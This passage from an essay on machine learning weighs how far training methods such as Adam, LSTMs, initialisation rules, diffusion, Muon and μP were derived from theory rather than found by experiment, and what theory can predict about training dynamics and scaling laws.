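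Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain much of the mismatch in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*. Each counterexample is a problem constructed to defeat settings of Adam that were fixed in advance, whereas people who train networks choose the settings after they have the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, Adam converges if β₂ is high enough. They tried 2,500 combinations of settings on each of two sets of small images, and the results fit the theory. They also derive the advice to raise β₂ when batches are small, and cite experiments on language models in which this helped.

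The theory of Adam has become useful, more than a decade after the method was introduced. Reddi and colleagues were right that the original convergence proof was flawed, but someone who followed their reasoning when choosing an optimiser in 2018 would probably have switched to AMSGrad, which most people who train networks have since ignored.

### The LSTM

Other methods began with an analysis, and the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is probably the best example. It is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own state back into itself. Training sends an error signal backwards through all the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by the feedback weight times the slope of the activation function. The slope of the function people used then is never more than 1/4. With a weight of 1, the signal shrinks by a factor of at least four per step and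 at least a million over ten steps, so the network can't learn that something it read long ago matters now.

Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis in Munich showed that the error signal used to train a recurrent network tends to vanish or explode because it is multiplied by a factor at each time step it passes back through. He and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then looked for a unit that would keep the signal constant. The factor has to equal exactly 1, so the unit must have no squashing function and must feed back to itself with a weight of 1. They added gates to control when this memory takes in and gives out information, and in 1997 reported that the network could learn artificial tasks with gaps of over 1,000 steps. The thesis predates the published result by six years, so its analysis can't be dismissed as an explanation made up afterwards.

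Even so, the analysis didn't produce the LSTM that people went on to use. In tests on long, continuous sequences, the memory's contents grew without limit. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins fixed this around 2000 by adding a forget gate, which lets the multiplier fall below 1. In 2015, Klaus Greff and colleagues compared eight LSTM variants in 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate was one of the two most important parts. LSTMs were the leading networks for speech and translation until Transformers replaced them in the late 2010s.

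### Choosing the starting parameters

The size of a network's random starting parameters matters a great deal. A unit with n inputs adds up n products of a weight and an input. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of the sum is n × Var(w) × (the average of the squared inputs). ReLU sets half of the values to zero, which halves that average. From one layer to the next, the variance of the signal therefore changes by a factor of

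½ × n × Var(w)

In a ReLU network, the weight variance Var(w) should be 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit, to keep the variance of the pre-activations steady across layers. With the older choice of 1/n, the pre-activation variance halves in each layer and falls by a factor of about a billion after 30 layers.

Kaiming He and colleagues published this rule in 2015. It let them train a 30-layer image network that didn't learn at all with an older rule. The derivation is close to ideal, because a few lines of algebra gave a number that researchers would otherwise have had to find by experiment. But the rule only made the network able to learn, and the network was still less accurate than one with 14 layers. The derivation was also prompted by experiments. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio had measured how signals and gradients changed from layer to layer in networks that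 trained badly, and then derived a similar rule for other activation functions.

Much widely used software still defaults to these rules. Many language models instead draw their initial weights at a fixed scale that someone found to work, such as the standard deviation of 0.02 in GPT-2.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015, drawing on the statistical physics of systems out of equilibrium. If one adds noise to an image in small enough steps, each reverse step has the same simple mathematical form as the forward step. A network can therefore learn the reversal one step at a time, which is much easier than learning to produce an image all at once.

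Diffusion models could generate images in 2015, but the images were much worse than those of rival methods. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made the method competitive in 2020. They used a better network, trained it to predict the noise in an image, and dropped the weights that the theory attaches to different amounts of noise. Dropping the weights improved the score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17, even though the original theory had made them look correct. Diederik Kingma and Ruiqi Gao gave a theoretical account of such changes to the weights in 2023.

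Many of the leading image and video generators now use diffusion or closely related methods. In these methods, a network that fitted its training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images, and theorists were still working out in 2025 why real networks produce new ones.

### Muon

Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced a newer optimiser, Muon, in late 2024. Adam treats every parameter separately, but most of a network's parameters belong to matrices. Any matrix M is equivalent to a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation, written M = UΣVᵀ. Muon takes the running average of the gradients for a matrix, sets all its stretches to 1, and moves the parameters by the result, UVᵀ. The parameters then move as far in directions where the average gradient is small as in directions where it is large.

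Some of the theory came first. In September 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that UVᵀ is the direction that reduces the error fastest when there is a limit on how much the update can stretch any input. They also suggested a quick way to compute it. Their paper built on Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018. Jordan's first results with Muon followed within weeks, in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Bernstein published a fuller derivation in 2025. He and Newhouse were also among Jordan's collaborators, so the theory and the experiments can't be fully separated.

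Jordan settled the details by what worked in the contest. He tuned the calculation to set the stretches only roughly to 1, because this was faster and training runs showed that the inaccuracy did no harm. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI scaled Muon up in 2025, it had to add a penalty on large parameters and adjust the size of the updates. It estimated that Muon needed about half as much computing as the usual version of Adam, and later used a modified Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned both optimisers carefully and found a smaller advantage for methods like Muon, which fell from about 1.4 times for small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

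Muon also fails on the counterexample of Heilman and Mohanty, and that doesn't seem to have put anyone off.

| Method | What prompted it | First evidence | First explanation | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Analysis of shrinking error signals, 1991 | Artificial memory tasks, 1997 | The same analysis | Led in speech and translation until Transformers |
| Starting scales | Measurements, then variance calculations | Deep networks, 2010 and 2015 | The same calculations | Still standard, alongside scales found by trial |
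| Adam | Two earlier optimisers | Tests on several kinds of model, 2014 | A proof for convex problems, with an error | The default for language models |
| Batch normalisation | A theory about unstable inputs | An image classifier, 2015 | The same theory, which a 2018 experiment undermined | Common in image networks |
| Diffusion | Statistical physics | Simple images, 2015; competitive images, 2020 | The physics, though later changes departed from it | Behind many image and video generators |
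| Gated layers | Earlier gated networks | Language models, 2016; Transformers, 2020 | An argument about gradients, 2016; a partial theory, 2026 | Standard in open language models |
| Muon | Theory of matrix optimisers | Timed training runs, 2024 | Part of it weeks earlier, more in 2025 | Used for some very large models |

### The "alchemy" dispute

Researchers have argued publicly about whether this record is a problem. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at the field's largest conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists discovered useful things, he said, such as ways to make glass and dye cloth, but their false theories held them back. He thought alchemy was tolerable for photo-sharing software but worrying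 for systems used in health care. As one example, he complained that everyone said batch normalisation reduced internal covariate shift, when nobody had shown that it did or defined the term properly.

Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He said inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also said the demand for theory had led most researchers to abandon neural networks for years, even though they worked. LeCun's examples were selective, and in physics theory has sometimes come first. For example, physicists predicted the positron before they observed it.

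Santurkar and colleagues answered Rahimi's complaint about batch normalisation within six months. Their experiment supports both sides' main points. The accepted explanation was as weak as Rahimi had said, and the method kept working anyway, as LeCun would have expected. Rahimi wanted more experiments too, but simpler ones that would isolate why something works.

### Could someone have derived these methods?

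If a method was explained only after it worked, its inventors didn't derive it from that explanation, but it may still have been possible to do so. The rule for setting starting parameters is an example. The calculation by He and colleagues uses only the arithmetic of variances, which was available decades earlier. Yann LeCun and others had recommended a variance of 1/n in 1998, yet Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that people commonly used a rule equivalent to 1/(3n), which makes signals fade quickly in a deep network. More careful theoretical work could have prevented many failed training runs.

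By contrast, researchers have known since 2020 that gated layers work, which should make a derivation much easier to find, but they have only a partial account of a much simpler network. This is some evidence that the derivation is hard, but not strong evidence, because companies gain little from explaining something that already works, and few people may have tried. A much more capable AI system might also succeed where human researchers haven't.

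The published record may also be misleading about how researchers found their methods. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the pseudonymous writer Branwen claims that papers systematically falsify the origins of ideas. On this view, researchers find something that works by trial and error, simplify it, work out why it works, and then write a paper in which the reasoning seems to come first. Besiroglu made much the same complaint. If they are right, experiment played a larger role than the papers suggest, and some methods in the table that seem to have come from theory may not have.

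Branwen doesn't provide a count, and some of the history doesn't fit the claim well. Hochreiter's thesis and the 2015 paper on diffusion both set out the theory years before the method was competitive. Branwen's own example is residual networks, a very successful design from 2015. Researchers had reached the right idea by thinking and published a version as early as 1988, but it did them little good for 27 years because they lacked the computing power to test it at a useful size.

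These cases are also famous, so they are as biased a sample as the physics predictions were. Batch normalisation and "divine benevolence" make good stories because the explanation failed or was missing. Correctly derived methods that worked as expected are less interesting to retell, and people tend to forget plausible derivations that led to poor methods.

In 2017, Günter Klambauer and colleagues, including Hochreiter, designed the SELU activation function to make a network's signals settle at mean 0 and variance 1 automatically, and proved that it does. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested SELU in a Transformer alongside many other proposals. Its final loss was worse than the unmodified network's, at 1.967 compared with 1.865. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the size of signals in simpler networks, whereas a Transformer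 already normalises its signals. But the proof didn't settle which network would score better.

Trial and error did poorly in the same comparison. The Evolved Transformer, which an automatic search had produced, had a loss of 1.890, also worse than the baseline's. GEGLU did well again, with a loss of 1.807, though Shazeer was among the researchers who ran this test too.

This is closer to a fair sample than a list of famous methods because it includes failures, but it still covers only ideas that somebody thought worth publishing. A fair sample would have to include everything a group of researchers considered over some period, even the ideas they abandoned. Before running anything, they would need to write down their reasons for each idea and how confident they were. Someone else would then test all the ideas at several sizes, tuning each with equal effort and repeating the runs enough times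 to measure the spread between them. One could then compare the success rates of the derived ideas and the guesses.

If 20% of derived ideas work and 10% of guesses do, detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 ideas of each kind. If each needed one run the size of Hugging Face's standard ablation, the total would be about 115,000 GPU hours, or $170,000 to $350,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assumed, not counting repeats or larger runs. Several companies could easily afford that, though persuading researchers to record their bad ideas would probably be harder.

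## What can be derived about a neural network before training it

Working through the arithmetic of a training run by hand takes as many steps as running it on a computer, so a derivation saves compute only if it reaches the answer in far fewer. The gas law does this for pressure, which it gives without tracking individual molecules. Theorists have found some similar shortcuts for neural networks, mostly for networks simpler than the ones people use.

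### Networks without activation functions

A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions. Multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product, so the extra layers don't let the network represent anything new. They do change how it learns, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli, works out exactly how the extra layers change learning.

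The smallest example multiplies its input by a parameter a and then by a parameter b. Suppose the correct multiplier is s, so that the loss is ½(s − ab)². If a and b start out equal and training takes very small steps, they stay equal, and their product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product grows slowly at first because u is small, then speeds up and levels off at s. A network with only one parameter, w, follows the simpler equation dw/dt = s − w and learns fastest at the start.

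A larger linear network learns many patterns at once. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together in the data. Under certain assumptions, each pattern behaves like a separate copy of the small example. The table gives the time a network takes to half-learn a strong pattern and a weak one when u starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

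| Pattern strength | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.45 |

A one-layer network learns both patterns at the same pace. A two-layer network has nearly finished learning the stronger pattern by time 1.3 but doesn't reach 10% of the weaker one until about 2.4. Between those times the loss hardly changes, so someone watching it might wrongly conclude that training had finished.

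Anyone who measures the strengths of the patterns in a data set can therefore calculate the whole learning curve without training the network. But the calculation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the starting parameters line up with the patterns, and that the training steps are tiny. It also leaves out activation functions, without which a network can't learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

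Some of the behaviour carries over to ordinary networks, which often learn simple functions before complicated ones. *Neural networks* (2023) describes how deep linear networks also reproduce patterns in children's learning, such as telling broad categories apart before narrow ones. However, these similarities are in the order in which things are learned, and the formulas don't give the timing for a practical network.

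In the two-parameter network, a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so the difference a² − b² stays exactly constant for any value of s. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes similar conservation laws for networks with ReLU or normalisation layers. These laws follow from symmetries, much as the conservation of energy does in physics, but hold only approximately at ordinary step sizes. They cannot be used to predict how well the network will perform, which is what a researcher usually wants to know.

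### Very wide networks

Networks with activation functions are easier to analyse when their layers are extremely wide. If the starting parameters have the usual variance of about 1/n, where n is the width, each parameter hardly moves during training, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. One can then treat the output as a linear function of the parameters, which makes training a kind of regression with a known solution.

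The solution depends on a kernel, a set of numbers K(x, x′) that measure how much correcting the network's output for example x also changes its output for x′. Suppose there are two training examples, with K = 2 for each example with itself and K = 1 between the two. If the network's errors on them are 1 and 1, each correction helps the other, and both errors shrink to 0.05 after one unit of time. If the errors are 1 and −1, the corrections interfere, and the errors shrink only to 0.37 and −0.37. Researchers can also use the kernel and the structure of the data to predict the network's average error on new examples. Simon and colleagues show that such predictions closely match experiments.

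This works only if the kernel stays fixed, which means the network's internal representations stay fixed too. An ordinary image network develops units that respond to edges, textures and objects, but an extremely wide network of this kind keeps the random units it started with. As a result, the theory often overestimates how much data a practical network needs. The calculation also takes a lot of computation for large datasets, since a kernel for a million examples has a trillion entries.

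Whether the representations change depends on the scale of the network's output as well as its width. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed this with a network of 200 hidden units that learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its parameters grew and turned towards the directions used by the smaller one. When they multiplied it by 30, the parameters barely moved, though the loss still fell. The kernel theory describes the network well when its output is multiplied by 30 but badly when it is multiplied by 0.1, and practical networks mostly behave more like the 0.1 case. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, may be an exception, since some recent evidence suggests it is close to the fixed-kernel case.

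### Choosing a step size for a larger network

Theorists have also derived rules for making networks wider while still letting their representations change. These rules, called the maximal update parameterisation (μP), are probably the most useful derivation in the field.

With Adam, the step size for the hidden layers should halve when the network's width doubles. Part of the reason is that each unit adds up n products, where n is the width. At the start of training the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. The changes made by training all push the output in a useful direction, so their combined effect grows as n. Since Adam moves each parameter by roughly the step size, doubling the width doubles the effect of one step unless the step size is halved. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096 therefore means dividing the step size by 16.

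Simon and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Transformers of several widths. Under the usual rules, the best step size falls as the network gets wider. Under μP it stays nearly the same, so researchers can find it on a narrow network and reuse it on a wider one. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues chose the settings for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters by tuning one with 40 million. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as training the large model.

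This is a case of reasoning replacing expensive training runs. If a few lines of algebra could have saved people years of tuning, that supports the claim that better thinking can save compute, even though the rule might be simple enough to get from a toy model or from measuring the best step size at several widths. The algebra can't supply the best step size for the narrow network, so researchers still have to find that by experiment.

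The rule is also exact only for infinite width. Like Hardy and Ramanujan's first formula for partitions, it doesn't specify how large n must be for it to be reliable, and theorists only partly understand why it works so well at practical widths. They have found two ways to take the infinite-depth limit. One divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers and the other by the square root of that number, and the two lead to different solutions in Transformers. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which is more important to study.

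### Training at the stability limit

A classic argument about step sizes gave the wrong answer for neural networks, and a more careful derivation explained why.

Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, subtracts the gradient multiplied by the step size η. Suppose the loss is ½sx², where x is the distance from the best value and s is the curvature. The gradient is sx, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηs. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires s to be below 2/η. For η = 0.02, the limit is 100:

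| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of the error after 50 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.2 | Practically 0 |
| 99 | −0.98 | 0.36 |
| 101 | −1.02 | 2.7 |
| 110 | −1.2 | About 9,100 |

The curvature of a neural network's loss varies by direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. The natural conclusion was that training succeeds because the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

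Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found otherwise. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training data instead of a small sample. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned from 5,000 small images. With a step size of 0.01, its sharpness rose past the limit of 200. The parameters began to swing back and forth, as the theory predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then started falling again. For the rest of training, it went up and down but fell overall, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

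The team saw the same thing with other networks and step sizes. When they reduced the step size partway through a run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again. They also derived limits for gradient descent with two kinds of momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. The formulas had no adjustable constants, and the sharpness settled at the predicted values.

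A researcher who followed the classic theory would have chosen a step size small enough to keep the sharpness under the limit. In one comparison, training this way took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. When VGG, an older image network, was trained with steps close to zero, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so a safe step size would have been below 0.0009. The algebra behind the limit was correct, but it assumed that the curvature stays constant as the parameters move.

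### Central flows

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained in 2022 why training recovers. Suppose the parameters have swung a distance x along the sharpest direction, u. If L is the loss and s the sharpness, the gradient at that point is roughly

∇L + xsu + ½x²∇s

where ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. The classic theory includes the first two terms, and the second one causes the swinging. The third appears because the sharpness changes from place to place. Since training moves against the gradient, this term pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the swing. Large swings therefore reduce the sharpness that caused them. Once it drops below 2/η they die down, and it starts to rise again.

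Following each swing is difficult, especially when the parameters are swinging in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, calculate the average path instead. Over many steps x is positive about as often as negative, so the term xsu averages out to zero. The term with x² doesn't. If σ² is the average of x², the average path follows

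dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇s)

where w stands for all the parameters. The unknown σ² has to be just large enough to hold the sharpness at 2/η, which gives

σ² = 2(−∇L·∇s) / ‖∇s‖²

The numerator reflects how quickly ordinary training would raise the sharpness, and the denominator reflects how strongly the swings lower it. For example, if −∇L·∇s is 3 and ‖∇s‖² is 60,000, then σ² is 0.0001 and a typical swing is 0.01. The swings also raise the average loss by σ²/η, which is 0.005 for a step size of 0.02. When several directions reach the limit together, a matrix replaces σ².

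The method predicts the path of the parameters, the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. Cohen and colleagues tested it on six kinds of network, including an LSTM, a Transformer and several image networks, using a subset of a standard image dataset and an artificial sorting task. In one run with a small image Transformer, the sharpness reached the limit after about 2,900 steps. After that, the predicted path stayed close to the real one, while the path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps drifted away. Later in the run, the parameters swung in three directions, and the calculation matched the average size of the swings in each.

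The researchers also applied the method to RMSProp, one of the optimisers Adam builds on. RMSProp's swings push it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When the researchers removed that push from their equations, training became slower. An insight like this might help someone design a better optimiser, but they would have to test it to know whether it was better.

The predictions get worse at large step sizes and for networks with ReLU. They are usually less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than for squared error. The method doesn't yet cover momentum or training on small random batches, which nearly all practical training uses. Cohen and colleagues expect it to hold for larger networks, since researchers have seen training at the stability limit in those too, but checking this takes too much computation.

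Central flows explain what happens in training, but using them to predict a run takes more computation than doing the run, so they can't replace the experiment. Following the average path requires computing the gradient at every point along it, as in ordinary training, and also repeatedly re-estimating the sharpest directions and how the curvature changes.

The derivation also assumes, based on experiments, that the sharpness stays near 2/η once it gets there. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved something similar for a simple function constructed for the purpose. For real networks, nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises.

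### Whether a general theory is coming

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe averages, such as the loss or the sharpness, and ignore individual parameters. They argue that neural networks are unusually well suited to a theory because researchers know the exact rule by which every parameter changes. They hope the theory will eventually remove much of the need for tuning, but they accept that theory plays little role in everyday deep learning now, and they expect an account of large language models to take a long time. Jeremy Cohen, the first author of both papers on the stability limit, is one of the 14 authors, so the group knows the work well but has a stake in it.

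In a 2025 position paper, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued that established theory already explains much of what people find mysterious about deep learning. He says networks can have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new data because they are biased toward simple solutions, and that existing mathematics can turn this bias into a guaranteed upper limit on their error. This may be right as an explanation, but the best of these limits depend on how far the trained network can be compressed, so they are of little use to someone deciding whether to train it.

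Wolfram is more pessimistic. For a 2024 essay, he trained some very simple networks and concluded that they find solutions that happen to work, without any mechanism a person could neatly describe. He compared this to building a wall from whatever irregular stones fit together. He expects that in general there is no shorter way to find out what such a system does than to run it.

Other sceptics point out that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have existed for only a few years, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a fair answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

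A better way to compare these views is to ask what each had predicted before anyone made the measurement.

| View | Predictions made beforehand | Explanations made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A theory is emerging | Step sizes that carry over to wider networks; average errors of networks near the fixed-kernel limit; the size of swings in full-batch training | Why training survives at the stability limit; why loss falls smoothly as networks grow; why larger batches allow larger steps |
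| Established theory is enough | Upper limits on error, calculated after training but before testing | Why networks with more parameters than examples can do well on new data |
| There is no compact theory | No numerical predictions | The lack of a theory so far; the untidy solutions in Wolfram's small networks |

The optimists have the best record here, but they have also been wrong. The classic stability argument was wrong about how training behaves past the limit, and the kernel theory overestimated how much data is needed. The sceptics have made fewer errors, partly because they have predicted so little. Their view also gave no reason to expect sharpness to settle at a value that can be calculated from the step size. Still, Wolfram could accept that some averages are predictable and maintain that the details aren't.

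Simon and colleagues make claims that could be proven wrong. They list ten open problems they expect a theory to solve within a decade, such as predicting scaling exponents in advance. They also describe a common belief among theorists that finite networks are just approximations of infinite ones, less accurate but requiring less compute. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would refute this belief.

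### What still needs a run

Between the questions that theory settles and those it can't touch, there are many where it reduces the number of runs. Batch size is a good example. Larger batches need fewer steps but process more examples in total. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a simple formula for this trade-off:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps, E is the number of examples, and S_min and E_min are the lowest values that could reach the same loss. A team that takes 1.5 times the minimum number of steps must process three times the minimum number of examples. The formula gives the whole curve from S_min and E_min, so the team still has to do a few runs but can avoid doing many.

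| What theory can do | Research questions |
|---|---|
| Answer without a training run | Whether a design can represent a given function at all; how much memory and arithmetic it needs; how large its starting parameters should be to keep signals steady |
| Reduce the number of runs | Which step size suits a larger network; how to adjust it for a new batch size; how to trade training time against total computing |
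| Leave open | Which of two designs will reach a lower loss; which optimiser will work best; which data to use; how quickly a new kind of model will improve with scale |

Researchers use much of their computing to answer the questions in the last row. Many of the answers depend on the data, which theorists usually replace with something simpler. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a standard image network could learn its training set perfectly even when the labels were random. The same design did well on new images after training on the true labels, but no better than chance after training on random ones. A theory based only on the network and optimiser could not predict this difference.

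Even a theory that perfectly predicted average results couldn't predict which of two nearly equal designs would do better in a single comparison. In Shazeer's short runs, for example, ReLU and Swish differed by less than the run-to-run spread, so the theory could correctly predict only that they were about equally good.

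## How the statistics of natural data limit derivation

The experiment with random labels is an extreme case of a general problem. A network's behaviour depends on its training data, and text and images have regularities that nobody could derive from layers and activation functions alone. For example, English speakers use some words thousands of times as often as others, and a patch of sky in a photograph usually has more sky next to it. A researcher who reasons only from the architecture lacks these facts. An important question is whether people can learn them with fewer resources than it takes to train networks.

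### The no-free-lunch theorem

People who make this argument often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. In a simple version, each input in a finite set has a correct label of yes or no, and every possible labelling of the set is equally likely. Any learning method that sees the correct labels of some inputs then has an expected error rate of exactly one half on the rest.

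Four inputs with binary labels have 16 possible labellings. Once the method has seen three labels, two labellings remain, and they differ only on the fourth input. Both are equally likely, so any guess about that input has a 50% chance of being right, however good the model is.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that every labelling is equally likely. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, that assumption already implies that the training data are no evidence about the other labels. Real data do provide such evidence. If a photograph shows a cat, a copy with one pixel changed almost certainly does too.

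Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this objection more precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that produces it. There are few short programs, so fewer than one labelling in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the plain list of labels. Nearly all labellings are therefore patternless, but data from real problems tend to have short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have a matching bias towards simplicity, and show that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields.

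*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that a method's success depends on how well it is aligned with the real world. The premise that the world is fairly orderly, which people knew long before there were computers, might be enough to explain why networks learn at all, without many experiments. But how much data a network needs depends on the details of that order, so researchers can't derive it from this premise alone.

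### The same learner on different data

Suppose a learner has to learn something made up of many components, where component i has size i^−(1+a). It picks up the largest components first, one for each training example. After n examples, its error is the total size of the components it hasn't reached:

(n+1)^−(1+a) + (n+2)^−(1+a) + … ≈ n^−a / a

The right-hand side is the area under the curve x^−(1+a) beyond x = n. To halve the error, the learner needs 2^(1/a) times as many examples.

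| a | Error left after 1,000 examples | Error left after 1,000,000 examples | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.08% | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 22% | 5.6% | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 47% | 24% | 1,024 times |

The learner is the same in every row and only the data differ, so no one could tell from the learner's code which row applies.

A better learner would still help. If it picked up two components from each example, it would need half as much data to reach any given error, whatever the value of a. But with the same amount of data, it would cut the error by 29% when a is 0.5 and by only 7% when a is 0.1.

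*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for linear models, which include extremely wide networks with a fixed kernel. In those networks, the kernel and the data together determine the sizes of the components. The rule assumes that these sizes follow a power law, and researchers have to examine data to know whether they do.

### Counting the dimensions of data

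A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as it gets more parameters, data or computing power. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^α

where N is the number of parameters and α is the scaling exponent. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest is the reducible loss. The exponent plays the same role as a in the toy model. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, cite exponents of about 0.076 for language models and 0.5 for image classifiers. Taken at face value, these mean that halving the loss requires about 9,100 times as many parameters for language but only four times as many for images.

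Sharma and Kaplan attribute such differences to the dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways the examples vary. Photographs of a cup on a turntable, under a lamp with a dimmer, may have a million pixels each. But only the angle of the cup and the brightness of the lamp vary, so the dimension of the data is two.

A ReLU network approximates a smooth function with flat pieces. In d dimensions, covering the function's domain takes about s^−d pieces of width s. The gap between a piece and the function is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. If the number of pieces is proportional to N, then s shrinks as N^(−1/d) and the loss as N^(−4/d), so α = 4/d. Halving s cuts the loss by a factor of 16 in any dimension, but it takes four times as many pieces in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

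On artificial data, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random networks with different numbers of inputs, up to 19, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. For GPT-style language models, the exponent of 0.076 implied a dimension d of about 53, but they measured at least 90.

The language result doesn't contradict the derivation, which gives only a minimum for the exponent because data with extra structure can be easier to learn. But the derivation would have been a very poor forecast. A researcher who took the exponent to be 4/90 would have expected to need nearly 6 million times as many parameters to halve the loss. Measuring the dimension also required a trained network, since Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the numbers in the network's final layer.

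Bahri and colleagues extend the argument to the number of training examples. They also find conditions under which the exponent doesn't depend on the data. For example, when a network of fixed size is trained on more examples, the gap between its loss and its final value shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples, on any data set. Their experiments support this, so deduction alone gives some exponents.

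In conditions where the data do matter, Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship between dimension and exponent on standard image sets as "less clear". Merging image labels into broader categories did not change the exponents, but using different images or adding noise changed them considerably.

Researchers can also use the theory to infer the dimension of data from a fitted exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) does this for molecular data, inferring a dimension of at least about 7.4 from an exponent of 0.54. This estimate is informative if the theory is right, but it doesn't test the theory.

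### Predicting a scaling exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues claim to give the first theory that predicts such an exponent for language models trained on real text. The theory has no adjustable constants and applies when the amount of training text, P tokens, limits the model's performance.

Knowing one token helps to predict another token n places later, but the correlation between them fades roughly as n^−β. A sample of P tokens also contains chance correlations of about 1/√P, which hide any real ones that are weaker. A model can therefore make use of context only up to the distance where n^−β = 1/√P, which is n = P^(1/2β). Seeing the last n tokens still leaves some uncertainty about the next one, and the part that a longer context would remove shrinks as n^−γ. Putting the two together, the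 reducible loss falls as

P^(−γ/2β)

TinyStories is a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its β is 0.88 and its γ is 0.325, so 100 times as much text lets a model use about 14 times as much context and cuts its reducible loss to 43% of what it was. The last column below gives the increase in text each exponent implies, with the range from its margin of error.

| Text | Predicted exponent | Extra text needed to halve the reducible loss |
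|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times (33 to 56) |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times (65 to 390) |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of this text. The measured exponents matched the predictions, within the margins of error, for all eight points on the WikiText curve and for up to ten of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve. This is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but the WikiText margin is wide enough to change the amount of text someone would have to collect by a factor of six.

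The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is available. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, so the architecture still matters. Their models used only a few tens of tokens of context, and the team doesn't know whether the theory holds for commercial models, which can process more than 100,000.

### Predicting a learning curve from images

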